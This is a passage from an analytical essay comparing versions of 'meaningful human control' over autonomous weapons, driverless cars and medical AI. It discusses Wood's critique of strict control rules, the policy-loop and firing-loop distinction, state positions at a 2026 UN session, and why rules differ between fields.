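Wood argues that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". Requiring a person to take part in every attack as it happens would prohibit all weapons that operate by themselves after launch, even though the rule looks like a condition on their use. He adds that it would cover many weapons that few people object to. His examples are anti-missile defences and the active protection systems that defend vehicles, which often work without a person approving or supervising each shot, and automatic defences against cyber attacks, which must act without human oversight to be effective.

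Wood also argues that the rule could prohibit a munition that releases several warheads, because each warhead's strike might count as an individual attack. This argument is unfair to Article 36, which accepted in 2013 that one attack may include several target objects. "In disguise" is also a poor description of Human Rights Watch's position. Wood himself quotes its 2016 statement that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can effectively guarantee meaningful control, and he acknowledges that the campaigners have openly called for bans.

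The point about missile defences is stronger. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules address it by allowing exceptions for defences that fire only at objects. But allowing exceptions means giving up the simple demand for the same human involvement in every attack, and states would have to negotiate each one.

On Wood's own reading, people can establish control before the attack. He uses the robotics researcher Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Humans need to be in the policy loop. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish tanks from cars but may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. The people who deploy it could choose the place and time with this in mind, as Kwik also advised, and require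 consistent readings from several sensors before it attacks.

Meaningful human control can be read as a requirement to use a weapon carefully, and a weapon that nobody can recall may satisfy it. Under a stricter reading, which requires control over each attack, the same weapon is prohibited however carefully the commander chooses the place and time. A government might accept one of these rules but never the other, so agreement on the phrase could not bring agreement on the obligation.

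Wood shows what a strict rule would do to existing weapons, but the statements from the UN session in September 2026 are more direct evidence of why governments oppose one. Singapore, for instance, objected that people could not exercise constant control over air defence. Negotiated exceptions might satisfy states that only wanted to keep their present defences. But Russia rejected further restrictions altogether, and China found limits on duration and area too restrictive. These positions are easier to explain if the governments also want freedom to build and use future weapons.

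Wood and the campaigners are also writing for different users, so much of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed on every fact about the weapon. Wood assumes that the people who develop and use these weapons act in good faith, and argues that no rules will matter if they do not. That assumption suits his question, which is whether a conscientious user can control an unsupervised weapon. It is a poor starting point for a treaty, because some governments will obey a rule only when others can check their conduct. A diplomat may therefore want a fixed limit on a weapon's running time even if a conscientious commander would not need one.

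### What researchers read and whom they answer to

The versions might also have stayed different because the communities seldom read one another's work. Firlej and Taeihagh's 2020 article, which compares human control over weapons and cars, is a small piece of evidence for this. The Delft philosophers had published their general theory in 2018 and its application to driving in 2019, but the article's reference list does not include Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven or Mecacci.

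Other papers do cite work from outside their own field. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre, Cummings and Ekelhof. Calvert discusses Kwik's framework for weapons at some length and criticises its focus on the operator. Wood cites work on automated driving and medicine. These few articles show that some of the people who disagree know each other's work, but establishing how often the communities cite each other would take a count across the whole literature.

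Wood, for example, describes the tracking condition in detail and then rejects it with the example of an office thermostat. He has set it to a temperature he likes. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and may fall ill if the room is too cold, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood maintains that it is still under his meaningful control and that he has simply forgotten his colleague.

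Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the system includes both Wood and the thermostat, so it can respond to the colleague's needs as long as Wood can change the setting. Wood anticipates this with a version in which he can change it only early in the morning. The system then fails to respond for the rest of the day, and the two sides have to decide whether to call that a loss of control or careless use of it. They already agree about what the thermostat does, so more reading would not settle the question.

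Institutions probably matter more than reading habits. The Pentagon can approve a weapon without consulting a vehicle regulator, and a vehicle regulator can approve a car without considering what the NGO Article 36 means by control, so each can keep using its own version with few consequences. Researchers at Delft can likewise revise the theory without the military's agreement.

The AI contracts of 2026 were an exception, because a company and a ministry had to accept the same wording. Google and the Pentagon agreed on a phrase that sets no test for whether it has been met. Parties can therefore sign the same text and still disagree about what it means, at least until a dispute forces someone to interpret it.

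### Where different rules do no harm

Firlej and Taeihagh expect detailed rules on human control to differ between fields. They separate direct control, in which a person operates a machine or can intervene, from indirect control, which people exercise through the machine's design. Standards have to cover the operator's qualifications, the override and the communication link for direct control, and testing, certification and what the machine does when something fails for indirect control. A weapon and a car may need different amounts of each kind of control, and a regulator can change the standards for one kind without changing those for the other.

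California's rules for driverless cars combined direct and indirect control, since a remote operator could take over and the car needed a two-way communication link. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that this resembles the American approach to weapons, where reliable design is backed by human intervention as a last resort. State rules varied even within one field and one country, but this distinction made them easy to compare.

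Healthcare gives another reason to expect the versions to vary. According to Calvert, most surgical robots reproduce the surgeon's movements, and the surgeon can override them at any moment. A rule about what happens after the last human command would be of little use there. With diagnostic software, the harder question is whether the doctor or the program makes the decision. Someone who receives a diagnosis or a rejection from an employer can also ask a person to review it. Calvert includes this "contestability" among the ideas his framework should incorporate, but a family living beside a targeted radar could hardly ask for such a review.

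Wood quotes Tsamados and colleagues, who suggest that solutions acceptable in the military may be at least equally acceptable in other fields, because those fields are at most as risky. This argument for deriving a common standard from weapons treats risk as a single scale, although different kinds of risk need different precautions. Limiting where and for how long a munition may search is a good precaution with a weapon, but it would not help a driver whose car has failed to recognise a broken-down van. The car needs better sensors or a more attentive driver.

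Firlej and Taeihagh think weapons and cars can have different rules as long as "override" or "human on the loop" means the same thing in both. They want common definitions, and warn that international standards may conflict if organisations keep writing them without a shared understanding of the terms. Much of the harm from the present divergence comes from people using the same phrase for different rules.

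Their argument also applies mainly to differences between fields, but the hardest disagreements are about the same weapon. Suppose two allied armies use the radar-seeking munition in a joint operation. One army's rules let the munition choose its target within limits that a commander has set, and the other's require a person to choose. The weapon, the farmland and the risk to the hamlet are identical, so a difference between fields cannot justify the different rules. The allies have to decide before the launch whose rule applies.
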